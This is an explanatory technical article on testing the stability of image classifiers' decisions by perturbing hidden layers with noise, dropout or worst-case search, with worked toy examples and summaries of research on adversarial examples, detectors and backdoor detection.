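# Testing the stability of a neural network's decisions by perturbing its hidden layers

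## What is perturbed, and what makes a decision unstable

A neural network classifier takes an input, such as a photograph, and outputs one label from a fixed list. In between, the data passes through a series of processing stages called hidden layers. The numbers that a layer produces for a particular input are its activations. After training, the network normally gives the same photograph the same label every time, so the label alone does not show how close the network came to outputting a different one.

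One way to test whether a decision is stable is to run the trained network several times on the same input, slightly disturb one or more hidden layers on each run, and count how often the label changes. If it changes too often, the decision counts as unstable, and a person or a slower check can review it. A high count is hard to interpret because researchers have used much the same measurement to look for tampered inputs, ordinary mistakes and faults in the network itself.

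### One image through a small classifier

CIFAR-10, a standard research collection, holds 60,000 colour photographs in ten classes, each 32 by 32 pixels. With three colour values per pixel, a photograph reaches the network as 3,072 numbers. In the notation of Carlini and Wagner (2017), in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Easily Detected*, layer *i* then computes

F^i(x) = ReLU(A^i · F^(i−1)(x) + b^i)

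Here x is the input, A^i is a matrix of weights and b^i is a list of offsets, both fixed by training, and ReLU replaces every negative number with zero. Each layer works on the output of the one before. The last layer produces a raw score for each class, called a logit, and the network predicts the class with the highest logit. The margin is the gap between the highest logit and the second highest. Softmax then turns the logits into probabilities that add up to one, without changing their order.

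For example, a toy network might have three classes (cat, dog and horse) and only two units in its last hidden layer. For one photograph, the activations in that layer are (2, 1). The output weights are (2, 0) for cat, (1, 1) for dog and (0, 1) for horse, with no offsets, so the logits are 4, 3 and 1. The network predicts "cat" with a margin of 1, and softmax gives "cat" a probability of roughly 70%.

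Moving the activations from (2, 1) to (1.5, 1.5) makes cat and dog tie at 3, and any further step in that direction makes the network classify the photograph as a dog. This move has length 0.71 and is the shortest that produces a tie. *Detecting Brittle Decisions for Free* (Ngnawé, Sahoo and colleagues, 2024) gives the general formula for this shortest length, which is the gap between two logits divided by the length of the difference between the two classes' weight vectors, here 1/√2. The effect of a disturbance depends on its direction as much as its size. A move of the same length to (2.5, 1.5) leaves the margin unchanged because the cat and dog logits both rise by 1.

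The toy network also shows why a high probability is a poor measure of stability. Multiplying all the output weights by three changes the logits to 12, 9 and 3 and raises the probability of "cat" to 95%, but the tie with "dog" is still at (1.5, 1.5), as far away as before. *APEX* (Ren, Luo and Li, 2026) reports a similar result for a real network on CIFAR-10. The network's average confidence rose steadily during training, while the amount of noise needed to change its predictions stayed nearly the same. *Beyond Confidence* (2026) draws the same distinction for language models. It defines a safety margin by how far the final hidden state can shift before the probabilities for the next token (a word or piece of a word) change unacceptably.

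### Adversarial examples and the size of a change

Much of the interest in unstable decisions comes from the discovery that tiny changes to an input can change a network's prediction. In *Intriguing properties of neural networks*, Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues (2013) found that they could do this almost at will by altering a test image too slightly for a person to notice. They named the altered images adversarial examples. *Most Convolutional Networks Suffer from Small Adversarial Perturbations* (2026) gives the example of a network that labels a picture of a panda correctly but mislabels a second picture that looks identical to the human eye.

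The perturbation is chosen deliberately rather than at random. *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples* (Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy, 2014) describes it as "small but intentionally worst-case". In a space of 3,072 dimensions, a random step typically has only about 1/55 of its length along any one chosen direction (55 is roughly the square root of 3,072). If the boundary between two classes is nearly flat, random noise therefore has to be about 55 times longer than the worst-case step to get equally far towards it. So a decision can withstand a lot of random noise and still be changed by a tiny optimised perturbation.

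Two measures are commonly used to define a "small" change. The L2 size is the ordinary length of the change, the square root of the sum of the squared changes to each number. The L-infinity size is the largest change to any single number. If three colour values change by 0.03, −0.04 and 0, the L2 size is 0.05 and the L-infinity size is 0.04. For CIFAR-10, Ngnawé and colleagues use an L-infinity limit of 8/255, so no colour value may change by more than 8 steps on a scale of 255. Changing all 3,072 values by that amount gives an L2 size of about 1.74, so limits in the two measures can't be compared directly. The same measures work for activations, but activations have no common scale, so a shift of 0.5 may be trivial in one layer and large in the next.

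### The procedure in five steps

1. Run the input through the undisturbed network and record the predicted class.
2. Perturb a hidden layer and run the input again. The simplest perturbation is random noise on the activations. Alternatives are test-time dropout, which switches off randomly chosen units, layer resampling, which replaces a layer's trained weights with newly drawn or earlier values, and an optimised search for the worst-case perturbation.
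3. If the perturbation is random, repeat with fresh randomness. Ren and colleagues used 1,000 runs per image on small pictures and cut this to 100 on ImageNet, a much larger collection, to save computing time.
4. Reduce the runs to one number, the sensitivity score. The plainest choice is the flip rate, the share of perturbed runs whose predicted class differs from the one in step 1.
5. Compare the score with a threshold, which the engineer has set beforehand on a calibration set of ordinary inputs that played no part in training. Flag the decision if the score is higher.

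In the cat example, suppose we add noise with a standard deviation of 0.55 to both activations in each of 30 runs, and 27 runs still give "cat" while 3 give "dog". The flip rate is 3/30, or 0.10, almost exactly what the geometry predicts for noise of that size. The decision passes if the threshold is 0.15 but is flagged if it is 0.05. Thirty runs give only a rough estimate, though, with a 95% confidence interval of about 2% to 27% for the true flip rate.

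*Adversarial Sample Detection for Deep Neural Network through Model Mutation Testing* (Wang, Dong and colleagues, 2018) calls this fraction the "label change rate" and computes it over a set of slightly altered copies of the network. The dropout detector that Carlini and Wagner examined instead measures how much the output probabilities vary from run to run, so it can detect variation too small to change the class. A worst-case search gives a distance rather than a rate (0.71 for the cat), and a smaller distance means a less stable decision.

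An engineer could also perturb the input or the weights instead of the activations. *AEGIS (2026)* flips, blurs, brightens and compresses an input image, then computes the share of altered copies that disagree with the majority label. Such changes reach a hidden layer only through the layers before it, so Ren and colleagues treat them as a restricted kind of activation perturbation, limited to activations that some altered image can produce. Noise added directly to the hidden layer has no such limit, which is useful for exploring the network but may be a drawback for judging a decision, since a label may flip at activations that no photograph would cause. Perturbing the weights changes the network for every input at once and can make it a worse network, so Wang and colleagues discard altered networks that keep less than 90% of the original accuracy.

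### Three questions for one measurement

A flip rate of 0.10 applies to one input, one network and one kind of disturbance. People want to use it to judge at least three things: whether somebody attacked the input, whether the decision is unreliable, and whether the model is fragile.

Wang and colleagues argue that this instability can help detect attacks because attackers usually look for the smallest change that alters the label. The resulting images tend to end up just across the decision boundary, where a slight disturbance can change the label back. *Deep learning models are vulnerable, but adversarial examples are even more vulnerable (2025)* reports a similar instability when parts of the image are covered. But ordinary mistakes sit near boundaries too. In Wang and colleagues' CIFAR-10 experiments, correctly classified images changed label in 2% to 7% of the altered networks, depending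 on the strength of the alteration. The rate was 20% to 41% for images from one of the strongest attacks of the period, by Carlini and Wagner, and 18% to 40% for untouched images that the network had misclassified. Two of the five attacks they tried produced lower rates than these ordinary mistakes at every strength. This overlap isn't a problem under Wang and colleagues' definition of "adversarial", which includes any misclassified input, but it makes the test much less useful for telling whether there is an attacker.

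An attack can move an image well past the decision boundary. The attack algorithm that Carlini and Wagner use has a setting for how far past the boundary to push the image, and pushing it further requires a larger change to the picture. If the image is pushed far enough, the network's decision is wrong but remains stable when its hidden layers are perturbed.

A decision is unreliable if it is likely to be wrong, whether or not an attacker is involved. *A Baseline for Detecting Misclassified and Out-of-Distribution Examples in Neural Networks* (Hendrycks and Gimpel, 2016) studied this problem separately from adversarial examples. The flip rate has some intuitive appeal as a measure of unreliability. When Ren and colleagues added noise to the activations for two unaltered CIFAR-10 pictures of horses, the typical horse kept its label in most runs, while the label of the unusual one soon changed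 to "bird" or "airplane". Even so, instability is only indirect evidence of error, since the unusual horse's original label was correct. And a network that has learned the wrong label for some kind of object may repeat the mistake in all thirty runs.

Fragility is a property of the model, and a single input reveals little about it. Ngnawé and colleagues point out that an attack success rate over a test set describes the network as a whole but doesn't identify which decisions are weak. They also point out that in a network with no resistance to attack, every input lies close to a boundary in input space, so distance to the boundary doesn't separate vulnerable inputs from safe ones. That distance is useful mainly in networks trained on adversarial examples, where only some inputs remain vulnerable.

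Some defects may not show up under small disturbances. An attacker creates a backdoored network by poisoning its training data so that a hidden trigger pattern makes the network predict a class the attacker chose. On ordinary inputs, the network behaves normally. Ren and colleagues raised the noise until it drowned out the input. Clean networks then spread their predictions over many classes, while most of the backdoored ones predicted the attacker's class in the vast majority of runs. This test relies on which class the runs converge on, which a flip rate for one photograph would not record.

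### Scoring a detector, and two kinds of attacker

Anyone who uses the score to detect attacks needs to know two rates. The false-positive rate is the share of ordinary inputs that are flagged, so 50 flags on 1,000 ordinary images is a rate of 5%. The detection rate is the share of attacked inputs that are flagged, so 150 flags on 200 attacked images is a rate of 75%. Lowering the threshold can raise these rates but never reduce them. Hendrycks and Gimpel warn against using accuracy instead, because attacked inputs may be rare. If one input in a thousand is an attack, a detector that never flags anything is 99.9% accurate. Carlini and Wagner ask researchers to report at least the detection rate at a 1% false-positive rate.

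AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve, is the probability that a randomly chosen bad case scores higher than a randomly chosen good one. It doesn't require a fixed threshold, and a value of 0.5 is guessing while 1 is perfect. Suppose two attacked images have flip rates of 0.30 and 0.10, and two ordinary images have 0.20 and 0.03. The attacked image scores higher in three of the four possible pairs, so the AUROC is 0.75. For the separate task of finding mistakes on CIFAR-10, Hendrycks and Gimpel reached 0.93 using only the highest softmax probability from a single normal run. That probability can misstate how far the boundary is and still rank decisions well within one network. Thirty perturbed runs have to beat this baseline to justify the extra computation.

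All these figures depend on what the attacker knows. An unaware attacker targets only the classifier, while an aware attacker also knows about the detector and designs the input to get past both. Carlini and Wagner call them zero-knowledge and perfect-knowledge adversaries, and tested the dropout detector against both, with 30 runs per image. Against an unaware attacker, the detector caught 95% of attacked CIFAR-10 images and 75% of those from MNIST, a collection of handwritten digits. For the aware attack, they optimised each image against many dropout-altered copies of the network at once, and about 98% of attempts succeeded. The US National Institute of Standards and Technology, NIST (2025), notes that the field has a history of publishing defences that hold against weak attackers and later fail against stronger ones. It also cites work showing that detecting adversarial examples is as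 hard as building a defence against them.

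## Adding noise to hidden activations

The most direct way to disturb a hidden layer is to add a random number to each of its activations. The engineer has to choose the kind of noise, its size, the layers that receive it and the number of runs. Ren and colleagues make a simple set of choices in their method APEX, short for "activation perturbation for exploration". They leave the input and the weights alone and add independent Gaussian noise after the activation function in every hidden layer:

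ã_ℓ = φ(z_ℓ) + σ ξ_ℓ

Here z_ℓ is the weighted sum that layer ℓ computes and φ is the activation function, for example ReLU. The term ξ_ℓ is a list of independent draws from a normal distribution with mean 0 and standard deviation 1, and σ sets the size of the noise. Each layer takes the previous layer's noisy output as input, so noise from the first layer passes through all the others.

The network runs T times, each with a fresh draw of noise. The share of runs that end in class k estimates that class's probability at noise level σ. The flip rate is the share of runs that end in any class other than the original. Because a flip rate holds for only one value of σ, Ren and colleagues also raise σ until the original class appears in at most half the runs. They call this level the escape noise.

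### Flip rate and distance in the linear case

The layers after the noisy one form a classifier of their own, with activations as its input. Suppose that this classifier has only two classes and that the margin changes linearly with the activations. Two things then describe the decision: the margin m, and its gradient g, which lists how fast the margin changes with each activation. Noise changes the margin to

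m + σ (g · ξ)

The term g · ξ is a weighted sum of independent normal draws, so it is also normal, with standard deviation |g|. The noisy margin therefore has mean m and standard deviation σ|g|. The label flips when the margin falls below zero, which gives

flip probability = Φ(−m / (σ|g|))

where Φ(t) is the probability that a standard normal draw falls below t.

A perturbation chosen to flip the decision should point directly against g, because the margin falls fastest in that direction, by |g| per unit of length. The smallest perturbation that flips the decision therefore has length m/|g|, the formula that gave 0.71 for the toy network.

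For example, in a layer of 4,096 units with margin m = 2, gradient length |g| = 4 and noise σ = 0.2, the margin has a standard deviation of 0.8. Zero is then 2.5 standard deviations away, so the decision flips in about 0.6% of runs. A perturbation of length 0.5 in the direction opposite to g is enough to flip it. The noise has a typical length of 0.2 × √4096 = 12.8, about 26 times longer, but it rarely flips the decision because its component along g is typically only 0.2.

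The two formulas together turn a flip rate into a distance:

distance = −σ Φ⁻¹(flip rate)

Ford, Gilmer and colleagues (2019), in *Adversarial Examples Are a Natural Consequence of Test Error in Noise*, tested this relationship on real image classifiers. For each image, they found the noise level that gave a 1% error rate, then used optimisation to search for the nearest error. For most images in CIFAR-10 and ImageNet, the distance to that error was close to the linear prediction. Adversarially trained networks departed most from the prediction, and their errors were further away than predicted. Equal flip rates in two differently trained networks therefore don't imply equal distances to the nearest error.

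The formula also applies to only one competing class at a time. In one of Ford and colleagues' examples, the network classified 0.1% of noisy copies of a panda photograph as "miniature poodle" at σ = 0.08. The formula predicts that error at distance 0.246, and a targeted search found it at 0.189. But an untargeted search found a different error at 0.024, where the network predicted "indri", a kind of lemur.

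Ford and colleagues perturbed images rather than hidden layers. The case for applying the same geometry to a hidden layer rests partly on *Robustness of classifiers* (Fawzi, Moosavi-Dezfooli and Frossard, 2016), which proves the square-root rule from the previous section for any classifier with smooth, sufficiently flat boundaries between pairs of classes. Under this rule, a random perturbation in d dimensions must be about √d times as long as the worst-case one to change the decision. The paper also studies an intermediate case, in which an optimiser searches only within k randomly chosen directions for the shortest perturbation that changes the decision. That perturbation is about √(d/k) times as long as the worst-case one. With k at 1% of d, the average ratio measured in four image classifiers was within 10% of this prediction. In the 4,096-unit example, a search restricted to 41 random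 directions would need a perturbation of length 5, compared with 0.5 for an unrestricted search and 12.8 for the noise.

### How many runs

A flip probability of 0.6% is hard to measure. Thirty runs have an 83% chance of producing no flip, and 100 runs have a 54% chance. A thousand runs would produce about six flips.

Raising σ takes less compute than adding runs. At σ = 0.5 the same decision flips in 16% of runs, a rate that 100 runs are enough to estimate reasonably well. To estimate the distance in the linear case, the most efficient noise level is the one that flips the decision in about 6% of runs. With 100 runs, the standard error is then about 13% of the distance. More noise makes flips more common but the linear approximation less reliable, because it moves the activations further from their original values.

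The position of the noise also affects how much computation the test takes. If only one layer receives noise, the engineer can compute everything before that layer once and rerun only the later layers. APEX adds noise from the first layer onwards, so almost the whole network has to run every time.

### Why escape noise isn't a distance

In the two-class linear case, the flip probability approaches one half as the noise level σ grows but never reaches it. More than half the runs therefore still produce the original class at any finite σ, so the escape noise is infinite whatever the margin. A finite escape noise requires something the linear two-class model leaves out, such as more classes or curved boundaries.

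In the toy network from the previous section, a third class changes how noise affects the decision. The activations for one photograph are (2, 1), and the logits are 4 for cat, 3 for dog and 1 for horse. Without the horse class, the output would be "cat" in more than half the runs, however much noise was added to that layer. With the horse class, the share of "cat" outputs falls to half at a σ of about 8 and approaches 45% as the noise grows further. The distance to the cat–dog boundary is 0.71 in both cases.

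The number of classes can greatly change escape noise. Suppose one class leads all its competitors by the same margin m, and every logit receives independent noise of equal size. With nine competitors, the leading class wins only half the runs when the noise in each logit has a standard deviation of about m/1.5. With 999 competitors, a standard deviation of about m/3.2 is enough, because the highest of 999 noisy logits is usually much higher than the highest of nine. Escape noise on CIFAR-10 is therefore not directly comparable with escape noise on ImageNet, which has a thousand classes.

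If the decision boundary bends around the original activations, noise can cross it in many directions, and more than half the runs may flip even with two classes. If the boundary bends away, fewer runs flip than the linear formula predicts. Fawzi and colleagues found little curvature near the test images they plotted, except at junctions where the boundaries of different classes meet. But *Optimism in the Face of Adversity* (2020) shows that the boundary near a data point can be sharply curved in some cross-sections, flat in others and very far away in random directions.

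Escape noise can still rank decisions within one network. Ren and colleagues found that it correlates strongly with two established measures of how typical an image is. But an unusually low value doesn't show whether the decision has a small margin, many close competitors or a curved boundary.

### From small noise to large noise

As σ grows, the prediction depends less on the input and eventually stops depending on it. Ren and colleagues prove this for networks with ReLU by splitting every noisy activation into two terms:

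ã_ℓ = σ v_ℓ + r_ℓ(x; σ)

The vector v_ℓ depends on the weights and the random draws but not on the input x. The remainder r_ℓ depends on x, but its size has an upper limit that doesn't grow with σ.

The proof goes through the network one layer at a time. In the first layer, v_1 is simply the noise ξ_1 and r_1 is the ordinary activation, which has a limited size because the inputs do. The later layers rely on two properties of ReLU. Multiplying its input by a positive number multiplies its output by the same number, and ReLU never increases the distance between two inputs. It follows that ReLU(σa + d) differs from σ ReLU(a) by at most the length of d. Setting a to W_ℓ v_(ℓ−1) and d to W_ℓ r_(ℓ−1) + b_ℓ gives

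v_ℓ = ReLU(W_ℓ v_(ℓ−1)) + ξ_ℓ

|r_ℓ| ≤ |W_ℓ| |r_(ℓ−1)| + |b_ℓ|

where |W_ℓ| is the most that the weight matrix can stretch any vector. The noise term grows in proportion to σ at every layer, while the limit on the remainder depends only on the weights, the offsets and the largest possible input.

With output weights U, the logits become σ U v_L plus an input-dependent term whose entries have magnitude at most a constant C. Dividing the logits by σ keeps their order but reduces this bound to C/σ. For a fixed draw of the noise, let Δ be the gap between the two largest entries of U v_L. Once σ exceeds 2C/Δ, the network predicts the same class for every input.

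If the noise draw in the toy network is (−1, 0.5), the logits are 4 − 2σ for cat, 3 − 0.5σ for dog and 1 + 0.5σ for horse. The prediction is still "cat" at σ = 0.5, but it is "dog" at σ = 1 and "horse" above σ = 2. For this photograph C is 4 and Δ is 1, so the general threshold is 8, four times the value needed for this draw. The threshold is likely to be even looser in a deep network, because C includes the product of all the layers' maximum stretches. The theorem shows that the input stops affecting the prediction once σ is large enough, but it is little help in choosing σ.

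Different noise draws favour different classes, so large noise produces a spread of predictions rather than one label. Ren and colleagues call this the large-noise regime and show that the spread depends only on the network. They compared the spreads for different images from CIFAR-100, which has 100 classes, and found that the differences fell quickly towards zero as σ rose. Large noise can help find faults in a whole model, including backdoors, but it can't be used to judge a single decision.

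To test a single decision, an engineer must keep the noise small enough that the input still largely determines the prediction. They can check this by running a few dozen unrelated inputs at the proposed σ. If the inputs all produce similar class distributions, σ is too large.

The shape of the noise seems to matter less than its size. Ren and colleagues compared Gaussian, uniform and Laplace noise, and the class distributions were almost the same at high noise levels. There's some reason to expect the same at low levels when thousands of units each contribute a little to the margin, because the sum of those contributions is then nearly normal whatever the shape of the noise. If the margin depends on only a few units, rare large draws could matter more.

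### Hidden states that no input can produce

Input changes reach a hidden layer only through the layers before it, which limits how they can change its activations. Ren and colleagues use derivatives to describe this limit. A small input change ε changes the activations by about Jε, where J is the matrix of derivatives of the activations with respect to the input, so small input changes can move the activations only in directions that J can produce. If a photograph of 3,072 numbers feeds a layer of 4,096 units, at least 1,024 of the layer's dimensions are out of reach.

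Adding noise directly to a layer can also produce states that no input could produce. ReLU never outputs a negative number, but Gaussian noise added after ReLU makes roughly half of the inactive units negative. If 1,000 units are at zero, the chance that none of them becomes negative is 1 in 2^1000. So when APEX perturbs a layer like this, practically every resulting state is unreachable from any input.

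In the linear case, restricting input changes can increase the distance to a flipped decision. Let g_R be the part of the margin gradient g that lies along reachable directions. By Fawzi and colleagues' formula for restricted perturbations, the smallest reachable change that flips the decision has length m/|g_R|. In the earlier example, |g| is 4. If g_R has a quarter of the squared length of g, then |g_R| is 2 and the distance doubles from 0.5 to 1. If g has no part along the reachable directions, no small input change can flip the decision, although the flip rate under unrestricted noise stays the same.

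Ren and colleagues have evidence that unrestricted noise reveals meaningful structure. They took two CIFAR-10 classes, deleted all the images of one, and gave its label to a random half of the other's images, so that both labels covered the same kind of image. As activation noise increased, predictions moved steadily from the original label to the other one, while noise on the input or the weights produced no consistent shift. But when they compared stability with how typical an image was, input noise and activation noise gave similar trends. Activation noise may therefore add little over input noise for ranking ordinary images.

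One way to make hidden noise more realistic is to add it before ReLU, which prevents negative activations and leaves units with strongly negative sums switched off. Another is to use multiplicative noise, which changes each activation by a random percentage, so inactive units stay at zero. *Internal noise in deep neural networks* (Maksimov, Moskvitin and Semenova, 2026) compares these options in small networks that classify handwritten digits. The networks use the sigmoid, an S-shaped activation function, and were consistently more accurate with noise added before it than after. In a network with one hidden layer, noise added after the sigmoid at the highest intensity cut accuracy from about 94% to 31.6% when it was additive and to 47.8% when it was multiplicative. A value of σ chosen for one kind of noise therefore can't simply be reused for another.

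A more elaborate option is to copy the pattern of real changes. *Neural Variability Enhances Artificial Network Robustness* (2026) records one layer's activations for original and modified inputs. It computes the covariance matrix C of the differences, which records how much each activation varies and which activations vary together, and then draws Gaussian noise with that covariance. The experiment compares this noise with independent noise of the same average variance per unit. It then retrains the later layers, so it doesn't test the method for flagging decisions, but the same procedure would work for that purpose. In the linear formula, √(gᵀCg) replaces σ|g|, so the flip rate depends on how much real input changes move the activations along the margin gradient. The noise still reflects only the input changes that the engineer included, and a Gaussian approximation can still produce impossible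 negative values.

### Scaling the noise to the layer

The effect of a given σ depends on the scale of a layer's activations. In a ReLU network, multiplying one layer's weights and offsets by ten and dividing the next layer's weights by ten leaves every prediction unchanged. Noise of the same σ in the rescaled layer would then be ten times smaller relative to the activations, and the flip rate would fall. APEX uses the same σ in every layer, so layers with small activations receive more noise relative to their size.

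*Using noise resilience for ranking generalization of deep neural networks* (2020) avoids this by scaling the noise to the activations. With a noise setting ν, the average squared length of the activation vector rises by a factor of 1 + ν. For an activation vector a in a layer of h units, this means

σ = √ν · |a| / √h

If the root-mean-square activation is 1 and ν is 0.04, then σ is 0.2, as in the earlier example. The noise is 20% of the activation vector's length, while the perturbation of length 0.5 is less than 1% of it.

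The noise can be scaled to the activations of the input under test or to an average over the calibration set. Scaling to each input removes the effect of overall activation size, which is useful if a brighter photograph produces larger activations and a larger margin without being easier to classify. But if activation size helps predict reliability, scaling to each input discards that information. Using the calibration average keeps it, and also prevents an unusual input from changing the amount of noise used to test it.

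Even proportional noise can have different effects at different points in a network. *Depth Registers Unlock W4A4 on SwiGLU* (2026) applied relative noise of up to 20% at two kinds of location in transformers, the type of network behind most language models. Prediction error grew almost linearly with the noise level σ when the noise entered just before the output step of the attention blocks, but roughly with the square of σ when it entered at the corresponding point in the feed-forward blocks, where the network multiplies two signals together.

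In practice, an engineer can set σ separately for each layer by raising the noise in one layer until it flips the decision in, say, 5% of runs on the calibration set, then doing the same for the next layer. Repeating the test at several noise levels also helps show whether the ranking of decisions holds. *False Fixed Points* (2025), which studies language models, used eight levels from 0.0025 to 0.05 to check a result first obtained at 0.01.

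### Early layers or late layers

Noise in an early layer passes through more of the network, but that doesn't guarantee a larger effect. *AG-REPA* (2026) points out that the later layers can amplify, preserve or reduce a perturbation, depending on its direction.

Maksimov and colleagues found that noise did more harm in the earlier layers of their digit classifiers. In a network with three hidden layers of 20 units, noise in the first hidden layer reduced accuracy more than the same noise in the last. They attribute this to the weight matrices after the noisy layer, which by their calculation multiply the noise variance by about 13, 17 and 24 in turn. This can't be the full explanation, because the slope of the sigmoid is never more than 1/4. Each pass through the sigmoid therefore divides the variance by at least 16, which cancels most or all of the growth between hidden layers.

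Trained networks can also suppress noise. *Stronger generalization bounds for deep nets via a compression approach* (2018) reports that noise injected at one layer has very little effect on higher layers. Its measure of noise sensitivity for a weight matrix M and an activation vector x is

|M|_F² |x|² / |Mx|²

where |M|_F² is the sum of the squared weights. The value is low when the matrix amplifies the actual signal more than it amplifies a typical random direction. For the toy network's output weights and activations (2, 1), the value is 35/26, or about 1.35. It would be 2 if the matrix treated all directions alike, so even this small layer favours the signal slightly over the noise.

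Ren and colleagues measured something different from Maksimov and colleagues, so their finding of greater sensitivity in deeper layers isn't directly comparable with the apparently opposite result. They added large noise to one layer at a time and recorded how widely the predictions spread over the classes. Predictions were sharply concentrated with noise in early layers and more dispersed with noise in deeper layers. A concentrated distribution doesn't imply a stable decision, because if early noise sends every run to the same wrong class, the spread is zero but the flip rate is 100%.

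It is safest to test each layer. *Walking Noise* (2022) adds noise to one layer at a time and records the midpoint noise level, a measure of how much noise the network tolerates before its accuracy collapses. This measure is similar to escape noise but describes a whole test set rather than a single input. *Resource-Efficient and Robust Inference of Deep and Bayesian Neural Networks* (2025) summarises this method and says that early layers may amplify noise, middle layers can compensate for it through redundancy, and late layers often remain fragile.

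Adding noise to every layer at once avoids having to choose a layer, but makes the result harder to interpret. *Explicit Regularisation in Gaussian Noise Injections* (2020) analyses how the noise from each layer accumulates in the final layer. For small independent noise, the variances add, so the standard deviation of the margin is about σ√(|g_1|² + |g_2|² + …), where g_i is the gradient of the margin with respect to layer i's activations. If three layers have gradients of length 4, 2 and 1, the standard deviation is about 4.6σ, compared with 4σ from the first layer alone. The most sensitive layer can therefore dominate the test, and you can't tell from the flip rate which layer it was.

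An older detector, described in *Detecting Adversarial Examples for Deep Neural Networks* (2019), selects which layers to perturb. Wang, Liu and Chang added noise to the weights of individual layers, compared how often the labels of attacked and natural images changed, and kept a few layers that separated the two groups well. For MobileNet, a compact image classifier, they reported a detection rate of up to 88% at a false-positive rate of about 5%. But selecting layers this way relies on examples of known attacks, and another attack may show up in different layers.

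### Searching for the worst case

Random noise rarely finds the perturbation that matters most, so an engineer may prefer to search for it. The usual algorithm is projected gradient descent, which *Harnessing the Vulnerability of Latent Layers in Adversarially Trained Models* (2019) describes as repeated gradient steps, each followed by a projection back into the allowed set. In a hidden layer with a size limit ρ, it works as follows:

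1. Start with a perturbation δ of zero, or a small random one.
2. Run the later layers on a + δ and compute the gradient of the margin with respect to the activations.
3. Move δ a fixed distance against the gradient.
4. If δ is now longer than ρ, shrink it to length ρ without changing its direction.
5. Repeat until the label changes or the allotted steps run out.

In the toy network, with ρ = 0.8 and a step length of 0.5, the first step reduces the cat–dog margin from 1 to 0.29. The second step would bring δ to length 1, so the algorithm shrinks δ to length 0.8. The activations are then about (1.43, 1.57), the margin is −0.13, and the network predicts "dog". With ρ = 0.5, the search would stop at a margin of 0.29, and the network would still predict "cat".

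Repeating the search with different limits gives an estimate of the smallest perturbation that flips the decision. This estimate is only an upper bound, because the search can settle on a poor solution and miss a smaller perturbation. Running it separately against several competing classes reduces that risk, as the panda example suggests. The search can also cover several layers at once. *Reliably fast adversarial training via latent adversarial perturbation* (2021) gives each chosen layer its own step size, though it does so to train more robust networks, not to test decisions.

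A worst-case search is better for estimating how close the nearest decision boundary is, especially if random noise flips the decision too rarely to count. It also gives the same answer each time if it starts from a perturbation of zero, and twenty gradient steps take far less computation than 1,000 random runs. Random noise is better for testing ordinary variation, such as small hardware errors, because it estimates how often the decision would flip.

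Noise is also a useful check on a gradient-based search. Some networks have gradients so close to zero that the optimiser makes no progress, which can make a fragile decision look stable. Random noise doesn't use gradients, and Ford and colleagues found that noise tests could distinguish robust networks from those that only looked robust because their gradients were near zero.

Unreachable states are a bigger problem for a search than for noise because the optimiser will follow any direction that reduces the margin, even an unrealistic one. In a ReLU layer, clipping the perturbed activations at zero after each step removes the most obvious impossible states, those with negative values. A stricter test would search over the input instead and measure how far the hidden activations move.

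### Measuring sensitivity without sampling

Sengupta and Anastasio (2026), in *Input-Dependent Fisher Information for Local Sensitivity Analysis of Medical Image Classifiers*, calculate local sensitivity directly from gradients. They define their measure for input images, but the same calculation applies to a hidden layer if its activations take the place of the input. For each class c, let p_c be its probability and g_c the gradient of the logarithm of that probability. The Fisher information matrix is

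F = Σ p_c g_c g_cᵀ

A small perturbation δ to the hidden activations changes the class probabilities by about ½ δᵀFδ, where F is the Fisher information matrix with respect to those activations. The change is measured by Kullback–Leibler divergence, a standard measure of the difference between two probability distributions. For a given small size, a perturbation along the eigenvector of F with the largest eigenvalue changes the probabilities most. If the perturbation is small, independent Gaussian noise with variance σ² in each activation, the average change is about ½σ² times the sum of the eigenvalues.

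For an image with a million pixels, F would have a million rows and columns. Sengupta and Anastasio instead use a much smaller matrix, with one row and one column per class, that has the same nonzero eigenvalues. Most of the computation goes into finding one gradient per class, so a medical test with two or three possible diagnoses takes less computation than ImageNet with its thousand classes. In experiments on chest X-rays, retinal scans and simulated brain scans, they replaced up to 3% of the pixels with noise. Performance fell more when they replaced the pixels most prominent in the sensitive directions than when they replaced the least prominent pixels in the rest of the image.

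The paper stresses that the measure is strictly local, and the two-class case shows why this is a problem for flagging unstable decisions. With two classes, F has only one nonzero eigenvalue, p_1 p_2 |g|², where g is again the gradient of the margin. If m = 2 and |g| = 4, the eigenvalue is about 1.68. Multiplying all the logits by three leaves the boundary in place, as in the toy network, but lowers the eigenvalue to about 0.36, so the decision looks almost five times less sensitive. Fisher information measures how fast the probabilities change, and an overconfident network's probabilities may hardly change until the activations are almost at the boundary. The ratio m/|g| is a better quick estimate for predicting flips. It needs one gradient for each competing class, and rescaling the logits doesn't change it.

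## Switching off units at test time

Test-time dropout disturbs a hidden layer by setting some of its activations to zero. It comes from dropout, a training method that reduces overfitting, which is when a network fits its training examples well but does worse on new ones. Each time the network processes a training example, dropout sets the outputs of a random subset of units to zero. The remaining units have to produce the right answer without them, which makes the network less likely to depend on any small group of units. After training, engineers normally turn dropout off and rescale the weights so that each layer receives about the same average input as it did during training.

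Test-time dropout leaves dropout on when the network makes predictions. Each pass uses a new random mask, which switches off each unit with probability r, the dropout rate. Dividing the surviving activations by 1 − r keeps each unit's average activation over the masks unchanged. In the toy network, with activations (2, 1) and r = 0.5, the four equally likely results are (4, 2), (4, 0), (0, 2) and (0, 0). The first two give "cat", the third gives a tie between dog and horse, and the last gives a tie between all three. Real layers have hundreds or thousands of units, so a single pass rarely loses this much.

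If the margin is linear in the activations, the random masks give it a variance of

r/(1 − r) · Σ (g_i a_i)²

where a_i is the activation of unit i and g_i is the margin's gradient with respect to it. Units that contribute most to the margin therefore matter most, and units at zero don't matter at all. Take the earlier layer of 4,096 units, with margin 2, gradient length 4 and a root-mean-square activation of 1. If the gradient is unrelated to the size of the activations, a dropout rate of 0.5 gives the margin a standard deviation of about 4, and the decision flips in about 31% of passes. Gaussian noise with σ = 0.2 flipped it in 0.6%. To match that noise, the dropout rate would have to be only about 4%.

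A dropout rate of 0.5, which is common in training, is a very large disturbance, so it's a sensible test mainly for networks trained with it. Most of the masked states still couldn't come from any photograph, but such a network has processed similar states throughout its training, whereas an ordinary network hasn't trained on states with added Gaussian noise.

### Passes as samples from a distribution over models

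*Dropout as a Bayesian Approximation* (Gal and Ghahramani, 2015) gave this procedure a statistical interpretation. In Bayesian statistics, training data makes some sets of weights more probable than others, and the resulting distribution is called the posterior. An ideal prediction would average the outputs of all possible networks, weighted by their posterior probability. If the probable networks give different outputs for the same input, the training data isn't enough to determine the answer.

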